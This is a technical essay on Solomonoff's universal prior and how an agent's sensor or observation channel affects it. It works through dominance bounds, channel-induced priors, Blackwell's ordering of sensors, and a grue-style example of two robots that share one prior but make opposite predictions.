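# Should a universal prior depend on an agent's own sensors?

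## Universal priors and observation streams

A universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of observations, meant as a starting point for learning about any subject. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed the best-known one in 1964, and researchers have since built theories of ideal prediction and ideally intelligent agents on it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare the prior's role in inductive reasoning to that of the standard axioms of set theory in mathematics, since each provides one general base from which every particular problem can start.

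A universal prior assigns probabilities to strings of symbols, but an agent receives any actual string through some sensor. A robot with a camera and a robot with only a microphone would receive quite different strings in the same room. Whether both should begin from the same prior depends on what "the same" means, and it can mean several things.

### Predicting a stream of bits

An agent's observation stream is the sequence of symbols it receives over time, which theorists usually write as bits. A prior $P$ attaches to each finite string $x$ the probability $P(x)$ that the stream begins with $x$. Prediction is then a matter of division. An agent that has received $x$ expects a 1 next with probability

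$$P(1 \mid x) = \frac{P(x1)}{P(x)},$$

where $x1$ is the string $x$ with a 1 added at the end.

Suppose $P$ splits its weight evenly between two hypotheses: every bit in the stream is 1, or each bit comes from a fair coin. The first bit is then 1 with probability 3/4. The string 111 has probability ½ + ½ · ⅛ = 9/16 and the string 1111 has ½ + ½ · 1/16 = 17/32, so after three ones the probability of a fourth is 17/18. The agent needs no further rule for learning from experience, because its prior already determines what it will expect after every possible history. This is why the choice of prior matters so much.

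Rathmanner and Hutter argue that a stream of bits is a general format for learning, since one can rephrase classification, regression and concept learning as problems of continuing a sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, agrees, to the extent that other learning problems can be coded into this format. The choice of coding can matter, however. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, remarks in a footnote that there are many ways to write the state of the stock market in bits and that the predictions will depend on which one is used, but sets this worry aside to pursue a different one.

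### Building the prior M

A prior that assigns the same probability to every string of a given length is useless for prediction, because the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after any history. Solomonoff instead assigned equal probability to all programs of a given length and used those programs to generate the streams.

The construction needs a machine that reads an input tape from left to right and writes bits on an output tape, without ever changing a bit it has written. A universal machine $U$ can imitate all the others. It first reads a code that identifies the machine to imitate, then treats the rest of the tape as that machine's input. The code has to mark its own end. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, number the machines and write each number in binary, preceded by one fewer zero than it has binary digits.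 Machine 5, which is 101 in binary, gets the code 00101.

Now fill the input tape with fair coin flips. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output of $U$ begins with $x$. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ that make $U$ print something beginning with $x$ and that contain no superfluous bits at the end.

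Indifference about each bit of a program gives shorter programs more weight, even though nobody has put in a preference for them. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives an example in which one bit decides between a carrot and a fruit, and if it is a fruit, a second bit decides between an apple and an orange. The carrot then has probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4, only because the carrot's code is shorter.

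The same thing happens with Neth's example, the string 0000000000. One program that fits it prints zeros forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones forever. In an ordinary programming language such as Python, the second program is longer because it must store the number ten and count up to it, though Neth points out that a suitably contrived universal machine reverses the order. Suppose, for illustration, that on some machine the first program takes 6 bits and the second takes 14. The first then contributes 1/64 to $M$ and the second 1/16,384, a ratio of 256 to 1. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the eleventh bit is another zero would be 256/257, or about 99.6%. The full sum includes many more programs, and a string can also gain weight by having many programs that print it.

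Some inputs make the machine print a few bits and then compute for ever without printing another. Because of them, probability leaks away:

$$M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1).$$

A function with this property is a semimeasure. For an ordinary probability measure, the two sides are equal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) interprets the value at $x$ as the probability that a string begins with $x$, and the gap between the two sides as the probability that the string ends at $x$. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example in which the empty string has probability 1 and each string of $n \geq 1$ bits has probability $2^{-n-1}$. The strings 0 and 1 then have probability 1/4 each, so half the probability is lost before the first bit and none is lost afterwards. This means the stream has a 1/2 chance of never starting, and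 if it does start, it is a series of coin flips.

The probabilities that a universal prior gives to the next bit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it includes stop printing. No algorithm can separate these programs from the ones that print forever, so a usable list of all predictors has to include both. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two are the same, and they propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a formal necessity. It can also be removed by rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to one.

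The description length $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the chosen universal machine. A string of a million ones has a small $K$, whereas a typical record of a million coin flips has a $K$ of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record reproduces it. The shortest programs contribute most of the sum that defines $M$, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the logarithms of the two differ by an amount on the order of the logarithm of the string's length.

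Predictors have description lengths too, because a predictor can be written as a program. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, averages all predictors $\nu$ in a very broad computable class, weighting each by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and gets $M$ back within a constant factor. Feeding random programs to a machine therefore amounts to averaging over hypotheses with a penalty for complexity. After $n$ ones in a row, $M$ assigns a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$ to a zero, because a program that breaks the run there must in effect contain the number $n$. Oddly, this makes a break after exactly $2^{20}$ ones more probable than a break after a nearby number with no comparably short description.

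### Dominance and the bound on log loss

One prior dominates another if it never assigns less than a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability. $M$ dominates every computable predictor $\nu$, and the proof takes two lines. Some machine, with a code of $c$ bits, turns coin flips into streams that have exactly the probabilities $\nu$. A random input opens with that code with probability $2^{-c}$, after which $U$ imitates the machine on further coin flips, so

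$$M(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

If the machine is number 5, with code 00101, then $M$ gives every string at least 1/32 of what $\nu$ gives it.

This becomes a guarantee about predictions once there is a way to score them. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, added up over time and measured in bits. A forecaster who gives every bit probability ½ loses one bit per step, and one who gives 99% to what then happens loses about 0.014. Since the step-by-step probabilities multiply to $M(x)$, the total loss of $M$ on the string $x$ is $-\log_2 M(x)$. Taking logarithms of the inequality above gives

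$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) + c.$$

If a competing predictor $\nu$ has a 100-bit code, the total loss of $M$ exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most 100 bits, however long the stream runs. Over a million steps, that is at most 0.0001 bits per step on average. With the shortest code, $c$ is $K(\nu)$ plus a constant that does not depend on $\nu$.

The bound assumes nothing about the stream's source; as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, an adversary may choose the bits. A stronger result holds if the stream comes from a computable distribution $\mu$. Hutter shows that the predictions of $M$ then converge to those of $\mu$ with probability one, and that the total expected error over all time, measured by a standard squared distance between distributions, is at most about $K(\mu) \ln 2$.

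However, rich sensors tend to make $K(\mu)$ large. Hutter considers a stream that repeats a single picture whose description takes a million bits. The bound on total error then allows about a million mistakes, which is too weak to be useful. A sharper bound on future errors depends only on the information about $\mu$ that the past observations lack, so it allows only a few mistakes after the first picture has been observed.

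The guarantee also requires a predictor that is not computable. Sterkenburg, following an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows how to construct a computable stream that any given computable predictor predicts badly, by choosing each bit to be one to which the predictor gives probability ½ or less. No computable predictor can therefore do about as well as all the others on every stream. $M$ can, but it is not computable. Programs can only approximate its values from below, and there is no general way to determine how close an approximation is.

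Everything so far has referred to one machine $U$, and there are infinitely many universal machines. Let $V$ be another. $U$ can imitate $V$ after reading a code of some length $c$, and $V$ can imitate $U$ after reading one of some length $d$. The argument for dominance, run in both directions, gives

$$2^{-c}\,M_V(x) \le M_U(x) \le 2^{d}\,M_V(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

Similarly, by the invariance theorem, the description lengths of a string on the two machines differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) uses this theorem to justify calling such priors "universal", though the theorem does not limit how large $c$ and $d$ can be.

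Marcus Hutter built the agent AIXI on this prior in 2000. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a reward and an observation, such as a camera image. It considers every program that could have computed its past observations and rewards from its past actions, weights each by $2^{-\ell}$ as before, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though others may do better in particular environments. The optimality is thus relative to the prior, and AIXI is no more computable than $M$ is. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with more general goals, which they still define on the agent's history of actions and observations.

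### One room, two sensors

An observation channel is the rule that turns events in the world into an agent's observation stream. It may be lossy, so that different events produce the same observation, or noisy, so that the same event produces different observations on different occasions.

Take a dark room with one lamp whose switch clicks. Once a second, a camera writes 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. A microphone in the same room writes 1 if there was a click during that second and 0 if there was none. The lamp starts off, comes on in the third second and goes off in the sixth:

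| Sensor | Observation stream |
|---|---|
| Camera | 0011100 |
| Microphone | 0010010 |

Both channels are lossy. A ringing telephone would leave no trace in the camera's stream, and a lamp of a different colour would leave none in the microphone's. But the two streams carry the same information about this lamp. Anyone who knows the lamp was off at the start can recover the camera's stream by counting the clicks, or recover the clicks by marking where the camera's stream changes. Converting one stream into the other is a re-encoding, a computable change to a stream's symbols that another computation can undo.

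Expositions of the universal prior tend to say little about the channel through which an agent receives its data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* asks readers to picture the machine's output as a binary record of the universe's history. It adds only in its closing questions that an agent observes a small part of the universe, so a hypothesis must simulate the agent's precise observations and include its location in space and time. Even the location is not enough, since a camera and a microphone in the same place record different data. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* says more bluntly that a Solomonoff predictor treats the world as a mechanism that outputs experiences, and that only sensory bits and action bits pass between the predictor and the world. $M$ is a distribution over those bits. This raises the questions of whether an agent's prior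 should change when its channel does, and in what sense a prior over observation streams could be the same for every agent.

In one sense, which this report calls *same prior*, all agents apply the same function $M$ to their own streams. The camera robot looks up $M(0011100)$, and the microphone robot looks up $M(0010010)$. Hutter has this sense in mind when he describes an objective prior as one that everybody without relevant extra knowledge should ideally adopt. Sharing a prior is attractive because if each new device needed its own, somebody would have to choose it, and that would bring back the problem Solomonoff set out to solve.

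A different demand, *same encoding*, is that re-encoding a stream should change no prediction. A robot should assign the same probability to the lamp being on in the next second whether it stores the lamp's states or its changes. Older rules for choosing priors fail here, as one of Hutter's examples shows. If an observer records ravens as black or not black and spreads the prior evenly over the possible proportions of black ones, the first raven is black with probability 1/2. If the categories are black, white and coloured, the same method gives 1/3, although nothing about the ravens has changed. Hutter proves that with the weights $2^{-K}$, such a regrouping changes the prior weight of a hypothesis by at most a constant factor, provided that a short program can carry it out.

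The strongest sense is *same world*, in which agents with equivalent evidence agree about the world. Each robot could work out the other's stream, so both should assign the same probability to the lamp being on a minute from now. Anyone who offers a universal prior as a foundation for science will want this agreement, because laboratories with different instruments are supposed to be able to settle on the same facts. But $M$ by itself has no term for lamps, so getting a probability for the lamp requires an added rule that connects the stream to the room.

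A prior can meet some of these demands without meeting the others. If both robots use $M$, each computes the probability that the lamp stays off in the eighth second as the probability that its next bit is 0, which is $M(0 \mid 0011100)$ for one and $M(0 \mid 0010010)$ for the other. The definition of $M$ does not require these two numbers to be equal, so the robots may disagree about the lamp even though they share a prior. Alternatively, a designer could start from a single distribution over the lamp's possible histories and derive from it the probability of each robot's streams. The robots would then agree about the lamp at every step, but they would be using two different functions, one of which gives 0011100 the probability that the other gives 0010010. A fair-coin prior would satisfy all three demands for these two robots, since coin flips re-encoded in this way are still coin flips,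 but neither robot would ever learn anything about the lamp.

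## What a sensor does to a prior

A designer can derive each robot's prior over observations from one prior over worlds. Suppose that in a given second the lamp in the dark room is off with probability 12/16, red with probability 3/16 and blue with probability 1/16, and that the camera writes 1 for either colour. The camera then writes 1 with probability 4/16. If it also misreports one second in ten at random, the probability of a 1 becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

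The same calculation works for whole histories. Let a world history $w$ be an endless string of bits that records what happens in a modelled world. Let the channel $h$ be a program that reads the history from left to right, flips coins if it is noisy, and writes observations that it never erases. For a prior $P$ over world histories, the channel-induced prior is

$$P_h(x) = \Pr\big[\,h(w) \text{ begins with } x\,\big], \qquad w \text{ drawn from } P.$$

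*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) calls this operation the transformation of a measure by a machine. Leonid Levin's 1971 thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), proves that if $P$ is computable and $h$ almost surely never stops writing, then $P_h$ is computable too. It also proves that every computable distribution over streams can be produced by sending fair coin flips through some such channel. The label "channel-induced" therefore excludes very little until somebody fixes the prior over worlds.

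A natural prior over world histories is $M$. A random program outputs the history of a world, the channel $h$ turns that history into observations, and $M_h(x)$ is the probability that those observations begin with $x$. An agent that knows its own channel but nothing else about the world could reasonably start from $M_h$. The alternative is to ignore the channel and apply $M$ directly to the observations.

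### Ignoring the channel costs at most about K(h) bits

The next three results are derivations made for this text. They need little beyond the dominance of $M$.

Chain two machines together. The universal machine $U$ writes a world history, $h$ reads it, and whenever $h$ needs a coin flip for its noise, it takes the next bit from the input tape. The chain turns coin flips into observations, so it is itself a machine that $U$ can imitate after reading some code $v$. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state dominance in a form that fits this case: $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-\ell(v)}$ times the probability that $U$ writes something beginning with $x$ when its input tape opens with $v$. If the code of the chain has $c$ bits, then

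$$M(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,M_h(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 M_h(x) + c.$$

A description of the chain needs only a description of $h$ and a fixed instruction to run $U$ first, so with the shortest code, $c$ is $K(h)$ plus a constant that does not depend on the channel.

If the chain were machine number 100 in the numbering described earlier, its code would have 13 bits. A robot that ignored its channel would lose at most 13 bits more than a robot that knew it, over its whole life and on every possible stream. The argument also works if we replace $M$ with any other computable prior $P$ over worlds, and the bound is then about $K(P) + K(h)$.

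How useful this bound is depends on the sensor. For a real camera, $h$ would have to locate the camera in the world history and then turn what happens there into pixels. If that took a million-bit program, the bound would be as weak as it was for the million-bit picture, and most of the loss might come early, when the agent has little experience and needs good predictions.

### When the induced prior is still universal

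The bound compares $M$ with $M_h$ in one direction only. It does not settle the other direction, which determines whether an agent that builds its prior from a world and a channel keeps Solomonoff's guarantee of predicting almost as well as any computable predictor.

It does if $h$ has a computable right inverse. This is a program $g$ that takes any observation stream $y$ and writes a world history, not necessarily the actual one, that would produce $y$, so that $h(g(y)) = y$. For example, if a camera sees only one of two lamps, $g$ can write a history in which the visible lamp follows the stream and the hidden lamp stays off.

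Now let $\nu$ be any computable measure over observation streams. Some program draws a stream from $\nu$ and runs $g$ on it, which makes it a program for writing world histories, with a code of about $K(\nu) + K(g)$ bits. $U$ runs this program with a probability of about 2 to the minus that length. When it does, $h$ reads the history and gives back the stream drawn from $\nu$. So, for some constant $a$,

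$$M_h(x) \ge 2^{-(K(\nu)+K(g)+a)}\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

A lossy sensor need not damage the prior. The induced prior dominates every computable measure, and the hidden lamp adds at most $K(g)$ bits plus a constant to the bound.

Without a computable right inverse, universality can fail. This can happen because the channel makes some streams impossible, as two of the sensors below do, but it can also happen when every stream is possible. Suppose a world history contains a verdict, true or false, on each sentence of arithmetic in turn. Each second, the sensor reads one more verdict, spends some time searching for a contradiction between the verdicts it has read and Peano's axioms of arithmetic, and writes 1 if it has found none so far. When it finds one, or when a switch elsewhere in the history goes off, it writes 0 and from then on copies an unrelated part of the history.

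Every stream can occur, including the stream of ones, because a complete and consistent list of verdicts exists. But *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (2014) recounts Jockusch and Soare's proof that the set of such lists is negligible, meaning that a program fed with coin flips has probability zero of writing one. The induced probability of $n$ ones in a row therefore tends to zero as $n$ grows. A universal prior must instead keep this probability above some fixed positive number, because "all ones" is a computable prediction.

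This example is contrived, and it requires infinite streams. For finite records, a program can search all possible histories until it finds one that fits, so a right inverse exists whenever every record is possible. Hutter proved for the finite case that if a short program $f$ maps descriptions of worlds to records, then the weights $2^{-K}$ of all the descriptions that give a record $y$ add up to $2^{-K(y)}$, within a constant factor.

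### Four sensors

The four channels below all read a world history of bits. Their bounds were again derived for this text. "Constant" means a number of bits that depends on the universal machine but not on the stream.

| Sensor | Induced prior | Most that $M$ can lose against it | Most that it can lose against $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverts every bit | $M(\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is $x$ inverted | A constant | The same constant |
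| Sends every bit twice | $M(w)$ if $x$ is $w$ with its bits doubled | A constant | Infinitely many bits, at the first unequal pair |
| Stuck at 0 | 1 for a run of zeros, otherwise 0 | The code length of a zero-printer | Infinitely many bits, at the first 1 |
| Flips each bit with known probability $e < ½$ | At most $(1-e)^n$ for any string of $n$ bits | About $K(e)$ plus a constant | No limit: the gap can grow with every step |

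The inverting sensor is harmless because a robot that looks up $M(0011100)$ when it should have looked up $M(1100011)$ loses at most the code length of a machine that runs $U$ and inverts its output. Since inverting twice restores the original, the same bound applies in both directions.

With doubled bits, a robot that knows its channel predicts every second bit with certainty. Suppose 500 coin flips reach it as a stream of 1,000 bits. A fair-coin prior over the stream would have a log loss of 1,000 bits, whereas $M_h$ loses at most 500 plus a constant. $M$ has to learn the doubling from the data, but it also loses at most 500 plus a larger constant. However, $M_h$ gives the string 01 probability zero, so if the transmitter ever sends a mismatched pair, the log loss is infinite and the next prediction requires dividing zero by zero. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin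 Kelly, says the predictor would "go into a coma".

$M$ loses little by not knowing in advance that a sensor is stuck at zero. If a program that prints zeros forever takes 6 bits, as in the earlier illustration, $M$ loses at most 6 bits on an endless run of zeros. Hutter's bound for deterministic streams then implies that the probabilities $M$ gives to a 1 sum to at most 6 ln 2, or about 4.2, over all time. The robot that is sure its sensor is stuck loses nothing while that is true, but its prediction fails if somebody repairs the sensor and it reports a 1.

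Noise harms the prior more slowly. To derive the table's entry, let $d$ be the number of places where the stream $x$ differs from the first $n$ bits of the history $w$. The channel turns $w$ into $x$ with probability $e^d(1-e)^{n-d}$, which is at most $(1-e)^n$ because $e$ is below one half. $M_h(x)$ is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with weights adding up to at most one, so it is also at most $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.1$, the induced prior loses an average of at least 0.152 bits per step on any stream. On a thousand zeros, its total loss is at least 152 bits, compared with at most 6 for $M$.

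So $M_h$ can give every string a positive probability and still not be universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes the limiting case, a machine that copies its random input. This machine assigns $n$ zeros probability $2^{-n}$, whereas a machine that always prints zeros assigns them probability 1, so the first probability can't stay above a fixed positive fraction of the second for all $n$. Young calls a machine surjective if it can produce every string and optimal if its prior dominates all the others, and proves that optimality is strictly stronger than surjectivity. In these terms, the prior is surjective but not optimal after a noisy channel, and not even surjective after the bits are doubled.

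$M_h$ still suits an agent whose sensor really is noisy. If a sensor flips one bit in ten, a thousand zeros in a row is extremely unlikely, and $M_h$ correctly gives it a very low probability. The large losses arise when the agent is mistaken about its channel. Knowing the channel reduces the loss by at most about $K(h)$ bits, while false certainty about it can increase the loss by any number of bits.

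The table assumes that the agent knows $e$ and that $e$ has a short description. If $e$ is an arbitrary number, we can use a machine that draws the flip probability uniformly between 0 and 1 before it starts. The average of $e^d(1-e)^{n-d}$ over all values of $e$ is 1 divided by $(n+1)\binom{n}{d}$, and the expression is never more than $n+1$ times this average for any single $e$. $M$ dominates the machine's prior, so it loses at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits plus a constant against an agent that knows $e$ exactly. After a million observations, $\log_2(n+1)$ is about 20 bits. For simple models with one unknown parameter, such as a coin with an unknown bias, Hutter gives a formula for Bayesian averages in which the growing part is half as large, about 10 bits on average. Troiani and Murfet prove a bound of this kind for $M$ itself.

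### Re-encoding is a change of machine

Let $s$ be the program that turns the microphone's clicks back into the camera's record of the lamp. The microphone robot looks up $M(0010010)$, the probability that $U$ writes something beginning with 0010010. But $U$ writes this exactly when the chain "run $U$, then apply $s$" writes something beginning with 0011100. Call the chain $V$. Then

$$M_U(0010010) = M_V(0011100),$$

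and the same holds for any other pair of matching streams.

$V$ is also a universal machine. It imitates a machine $T$ when given the code for "run $T$, then turn states into clicks", because the final step of $V$ turns the clicks back into states. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines a universal machine using a list of all machines and a self-delimiting code for the places on the list. $V$ satisfies this definition because re-encoding only rearranges the list. This argument, too, was made for this text. It covers every re-encoding that works bit by bit and that a program can undo bit by bit. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) states this condition exactly.

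The two robots are therefore like two agents who watch the same stream with different universal machines. Their total losses on the lamp's history can differ by at most a constant, roughly the description length of the conversion. Same encoding, the requirement that re-encoding change no prediction, holds for $M$ only in this loose sense. The robots can still differ greatly on a single prediction, because the bound applies only to the total.

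Changing the machine, in turn, amounts to changing the weights on hypotheses. The two constructions described earlier, random programs and a weighted average of predictors, give the same prior within a constant factor. Wood and colleagues prove a stronger result for averages that give positive weight to every predictor that a program can approximate from below. Ignoring the value at the empty string, the set of these averages is identical to the set of priors built from random programs (Solomonoff priors).

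An agent that is unsure of its channel can therefore use the average ½$M$ + ½$M_h$, which loses at most one bit more than the better of the two on any stream. $M_h$ is already among the predictors that $M$ averages, so the new prior only gives it more weight. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, the result is again a Solomonoff prior, for some other universal machine, so an agent can favour its own sensor in this way and still use a universal prior.

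Sterkenburg's 2015 paper extends the theorem by showing that the coin flips need not be fair, or even independent. Any computable measure over inputs works, as long as no single infinite input has positive probability and no machine's code has probability zero. For example, if a universal machine receives bits that are 0 nine times out of ten, its output prior is exactly one that some other universal machine produces from fair flips. Sterkenburg takes this to undermine the usual justifications of $M$ by indifference or Occam's razor, since both rely on fair flips to give equally long programs equal weight.

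Distorting the random input to the machines doesn't change the class of priors, because the list of machines includes ones that compensate for the distortion. A noisy sensor distorts the output instead, and no machine comes after it to compensate.

Universality, in the sense of dominance, also covers slightly more than the Solomonoff priors. Wood and colleagues construct a prior that gives each value of the first bit probability one half and still dominates everything $M$ dominates. It is not a Solomonoff prior, because a Solomonoff prior's probabilities for the first bit always sum to less than one. The convergence theorems need only dominance, so an induced prior with that property predicts well in the long run even if no universal machine produces it.

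### What no prior over streams can repair

The camera writes 1 for a red lamp and for a blue one. Let $w$ and $w'$ be two histories that differ only in the lamp's colour. Both give the observed stream $x$ the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(w \mid x)}{P(w' \mid x)} = \frac{P(w)}{P(w')}.$$

A designer who begins with odds of three to one on red will still have those odds after a million seconds. Another designer may begin with odds of one to three. The two will assign the same probability to every observation stream, so they will make the same predictions and suffer the same losses, but they will never agree about the colour. Similarly, Ebtekar and colleagues note in a footnote that a machine learning algorithm that depends only on its training data cannot distinguish between target functions that produce the same data. Replacing $M$ with $M_h$ or any other prior over streams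 does not help, because only a better sensor or an assumption about worlds can settle the colour.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell gave a criterion for when one sensor, or channel, is better than another. One channel is a garbling of another if its output can be produced by processing the other's output, with added randomness if necessary. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee et al., 2017) states Blackwell's theorem for channels with finitely many inputs and outputs. Channel A is a garbling of channel B exactly when every agent can expect to do at least as well with B as with A, whatever its goals and its prior over the states of the world. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adds an equivalent condition: under every prior, the beliefs that agents end up with are more spread out after using B than after using A.

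This order ranks the four sensors when applied to histories of a fixed length. The inverting and doubling sensors are as good as a perfect one, because an agent can recover the history from the stream. The stuck sensor ranks lowest, and noisy sensors fall in between. A sensor with 20% errors is a garbling of one with 10% errors, since flipping each bit of the 10% sensor's output with probability 1/8 gives an error rate of 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2.

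How much a sensor reveals about the world does not determine whether its induced prior is universal. The doubling sensor loses no information about the world, but its induced prior gives 01 probability zero. The camera that misses the second lamp still induces a universal prior, even though it loses half the world. An agent that completely trusted its model of its sensor could therefore make the sensor more informative and lose the guarantee that its prior can handle any computable stream.

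Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked, because which one is better depends on the payoffs. Rauh and colleagues consider two channels that report on a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the lamp, this means one sensor always recognises "on" but mistakes "off" for "on" a tenth of the time, while the other always recognises "off" but mistakes "on" for "off" a tenth of the time. If a correct guess is worth 2 when the lamp is off and 1 when it is on, the first sensor is worth 1.40 on average and the second 1.45. If the payoffs are swapped, the first is worth 1.45 and the second 1.40.

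Counting the bits of information that each sensor carries about the world doesn't help either. Rauh and colleagues also construct two channels, the first of which carries at least as much Shannon information as the second under every distribution of inputs. Yet in one decision problem, an agent with the first channel can expect a payoff of only 3/8, while an agent with the second can expect 1/2. The first channel's extra information is about states in which the agent's choice makes no difference.

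When Blackwell's order cannot rank two agents' sensors, the evidence the agents share may not be well defined. One way to define it is as the most informative channel that is a garbling of both sensors, but *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that such a channel need not exist. The demand for *same world*, that agents with equivalent evidence agree, is clearest when each agent can compute the other's stream, as the camera and microphone robots can.

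## Two agents with one prior and opposite predictions

Two agents may use the same prior $M$, each be able to compute the other's stream, and still make opposite predictions with near certainty. The clearest example comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman set out in 1955.

Goodman invented the word "grue", which he defined using a future time $t$. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. The same observations thus seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald first examined after $t$. Neither hypothesis requires an emerald to change colour. If all emeralds are grue, those not examined before $t$ have been blue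 all along.

Goodman originally aimed his puzzle at a theory of confirmation that did not use probabilities. The puzzle becomes relevant to universal priors if we replace its two vocabularies with two sensors.

### Nearly a million zeros

Suppose two robots examine the same emeralds in the same order. The colour robot's sensor writes 0 for green and 1 for blue, while the grue robot's sensor writes 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Let $t$ fall just after emerald number 982,093.

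| Emerald | Colour robot receives | Grue robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before $t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, examined before $t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Green, examined after $t$ | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, examined after $t$ | 1 | 0 |

All the emeralds examined up to $t$ are green, so both robots have received $n$ = 982,093 zeros. Both now look up the same number, $M(0 \mid 0^n)$, where $0^n$ is a string of $n$ zeros. It is very close to 1, so both expect another 0. The colour robot therefore predicts a green emerald, while the grue robot predicts a grue one, which after $t$ means a blue one.

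The probability that a run breaks after exactly $n$ symbols is about $2^{-K(n)}$, so the strength of the disagreement depends on how many bits it takes to name $n$. In binary, 982,093 has 20 digits, and a program that contains it must also mark where the number ends. One way is to state the number of digits first, using the same code that numbered the machines earlier. In that code, 20 is 000010100, which takes 9 bits. The 20 digits follow, for a total of 29 bits. Some numbers of this size have much shorter descriptions, but most do not. Therefore

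$$M(1 \mid 0^n) \approx 2^{-29} \approx \frac{1}{537{,}000{,}000},$$

up to a factor that depends on the universal machine. If the instruction to switch symbols adds ten bits to a program, for example, the probability is nearer $2^{-39}$.

Each robot therefore assigns the other's prediction a probability of about 1 in 537 million. The colour robot would risk £500 million to win £1 on a bet that the next emerald is green, and the grue robot would make the same bet on blue. A bookmaker who took both bets would gain £499,999,999 whether the emerald was green or blue.

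The disagreement tends to be worse the more evidence the robots have shared by time $t$. If $t$ had fallen after emerald 983, the same code would have named it in 17 bits, and each robot would have given the other's prediction a probability of about 1 in 131,000. The disagreement is smaller when $t$ is a round number, such as the 1,000,000 that Rathmanner and Hutter contrast with 982,093. A program can write a million as $10^6$, and the code above needs only 7 bits for 10 and 5 bits for 6. The probability would then be about $2^{-12}$, times a factor for the instructions, so each robot would still strongly expect its own next symbol to be 0.

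### What the mistaken robot loses

Suppose emerald 982,094 and all later ones are green. The colour robot receives another 0, but the grue robot receives a 1, to which it had given a probability of about $2^{-29}$, so its log loss on that observation is about 29 bits.

The grue robot's full stream is now $n$ zeros followed by ones forever. A program that prints this stream has to contain $n$ and a few instructions. By the dominance of $M$, there is a constant $c$ such that

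$$-\log_2 M(0^n 1^m) \le 29 + c \quad \text{for every } m.$$

The surprise at $t$ accounts for about 29 of these bits, so all later observations together add at most a constant that does not depend on $n$.

The grue robot recovers quickly because "ones from now on" and "a single 1, then zeros again" both require bits to specify $n$. Those bits cancel out when the robot compares the two hypotheses, leaving a difference of only a few bits of instructions. After a few more ones, the grue robot confidently predicts bleen emeralds. These are green, so the two robots agree again.

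Averaged over a million observations, the grue robot's mistake adds about 0.00003 bits of log loss per step. The guarantee about log loss holds for both robots, even when they contradict each other, because it limits only the total. The bound on re-encoding also holds. A program of about 29 bits plus a constant can convert either stream into the other by inverting every bit after the first $n$. A single prediction accounts for almost all of the difference in loss that this bound allows between the robots. If the later emeralds had been blue, the colour robot would have incurred the 29-bit loss instead.

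A more complicated sensor could reverse its symbols at several arbitrary times, and each reversal could require about 29 more bits. Recovery is certain in this example because both streams are computable. But according to Sterkenburg, for any two Solomonoff priors there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### The argument

The example gives an argument with four premises:

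1. Each robot's stream can be computed from the other's, so the robots have equivalent evidence about the emeralds.
2. Both robots apply the same $M$ to their own streams.
3. After $n$ zeros, $M$ gives another 0 a probability close to 1.
4. The next 0 means a green emerald for one robot and a blue one for the other.

It follows that *same prior* does not give *same world*.

The third premise matters less than it seems to. Let $p$ be the shared prior's probability of another 0. The colour robot then gives green a probability of $p$, and the grue robot gives blue the same probability. If green and blue are the only possible outcomes, the robots agree only if $p$ is exactly ½. A different universal machine would change $p$, and might make both robots expect a 1, but they would still disagree about the emerald's colour.

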